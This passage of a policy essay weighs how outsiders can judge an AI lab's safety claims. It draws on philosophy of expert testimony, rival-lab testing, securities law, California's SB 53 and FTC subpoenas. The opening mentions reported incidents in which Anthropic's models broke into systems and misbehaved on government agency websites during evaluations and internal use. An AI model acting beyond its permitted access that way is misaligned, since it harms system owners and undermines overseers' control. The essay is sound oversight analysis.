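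Anthropic's case falls in between. The British institute had already published its findings and METR was due to review the incidents, so keeping to the misconfiguration explanation would have been awkward. But nobody outside the company knew about the January break-in until Anthropic disclosed it. Anthropic later published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes milder misbehaviour, including on websites run by US government agencies.

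A correction should also restore some kinds of trust more than others. An outsider could reasonably become more confident that Anthropic will admit its mistakes, and still wait a month before believing its first explanation of the next one. The letter, the "factor of 2" and probably the miscounted survey answer were all wrong in the company's favor. Three errors are a small sample, and critics and evaluators were looking for errors. But if the next few also favor the company, readers should start correcting for it themselves.

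### Judging experts without being one

Few people in Congress can read a transcript of a hacking exercise and say whether the model was misaligned. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five things she could consider: how well each expert argues and answers the other, how many other experts agree with each, what credentials each has, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before. Track records are the most promising, because a novice can often check a prediction that she could not have made herself. For example, she can see whether an eclipse happened on the day an astronomer predicted, even if she knows no astronomy.

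Goldman also warned against judging a claim just by how many people agree with it. If a guru's followers believe whatever he tells them, the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond his own word. Agreement is evidence only if the others would have noticed, and said so, if he were wrong.

Elizabeth Anderson, another philosopher, was more optimistic. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argued that anyone with internet access and an ordinary education can judge whom to believe about climate change. They can check who has relevant expertise, whether a speaker has a conflict of interest or has misled people before, whether the speaker answers criticism or just repeats refuted claims, and whether the experts mostly agree. Anthropic does fairly badly on the test for conflicts of interest and misleading people, and fairly well on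 the test for answering criticism, since it did change its account of the hacking.

Both methods work best when many experts with different interests can see the same evidence. Climate scientists work at universities in dozens of countries, and anyone can download the temperature records. But most people who understand Anthropic's newest model in detail work for Anthropic. They also have the most to gain, so they pass Goldman's test for credentials but fail his test for interests. There can't be a consensus about a model that hardly anyone has seen. Many of the outside experts used to work at a lab, have friends at one or might like a job there, so ten of them agreeing may count as only two or three independent opinions.

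Track records still help a bit. Later events can disprove METR's June judgment about what Mythos 5 could not do, or a lab's forecast of when its models will cross a threshold. But a good record of predicting what models can do is only weak evidence of an ability to predict catastrophes, because nobody has had a chance to practise predicting those.

Rival labs are an underrated source of evidence about a lab's safety. OpenAI's researchers have the expertise to find faults in Anthropic's models and good reason to look, and vice versa. The two companies tested each other's released models in 2025 and published the results. Each wants to look safer than the other, but both benefit if the industry looks safe enough to leave alone. A rival's specific criticism is therefore stronger evidence than agreement among rivals that there is no problem.

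### Making false statements expensive

When outsiders can't check a statement, the law can at least punish the speaker if it turns out to be false. Anthropic's share prospectus, known as an S-1, is the most strictly regulated account the company has written of itself. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if it contains a materially false statement or a material omission that makes it misleading, and the company is liable even for an honest mistake.

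The prospectus warns of existential risks more bluntly than Amodei did on television with Anderson Cooper. The two statements are compatible, but the contrast shows the incentive this law creates. Investors sue companies for hiding risks and almost never for exaggerating them, so a prospectus is a better check on a lab's assurances than on its warnings.

The prospectus's value as a check on safety policies depends on how specific its wording is. Courts generally treat phrases like "safety-first" as sales talk that no sensible investor relies on. The Supreme Court also held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, although it can mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about how they formed it. So "we believe our safeguards are adequate" is fairly safe to write, while "we test every model before our staff use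 it" could make the company liable if it's false. Anyone comparing the prospectus with Anthropic's public messages should look for specific factual claims like the second, and for public promises that become beliefs or intentions in a document investors can sue over. Even then, the law protects people who bought shares, not non-shareholders harmed by a model.

California's SB 53 addresses safety claims more directly. It forbids developers of the most powerful models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and may not mislead anyone about whether they follow it. They can redact trade secrets, but they must say what kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years. The law also protects employees who report certain dangers, which matters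 because they may be the only people who know that a statement is false.

SB 53 has obvious weaknesses. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation, or about a millionth of what Anthropic was worth before it went public. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. That is fair to companies that make honest mistakes, but the exemption would probably also cover a phrase like "best understood as". A company also can't violate a commitment that its framework doesn't contain. Anthropic's compliance framework makes no commitments about models used only by its own staff, so SB 53 gives outsiders little assurance about those models.

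Both laws mostly work after someone has discovered the falsehood, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, can look for one itself. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

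Anthropic can decline METR's requests, but it needs a legal reason to resist an FTC subpoena. The commission could therefore compare what engineers wrote to each other in July with what the company told the public in August, but it has less experience than METR in judging whether a model is dangerous. An investigation also doesn't establish wrongdoing, and the same administration has already fought Anthropic over other matters, so outsiders should judge any accusation by the documents the FTC produces. Closing the case without charges would mean only that the FTC had not brought a case that the companies deceived their customers, though the companies may be tempted to present it as evidence that their models are safe. A lab that was honestly wrong about its models could also avoid such a case.
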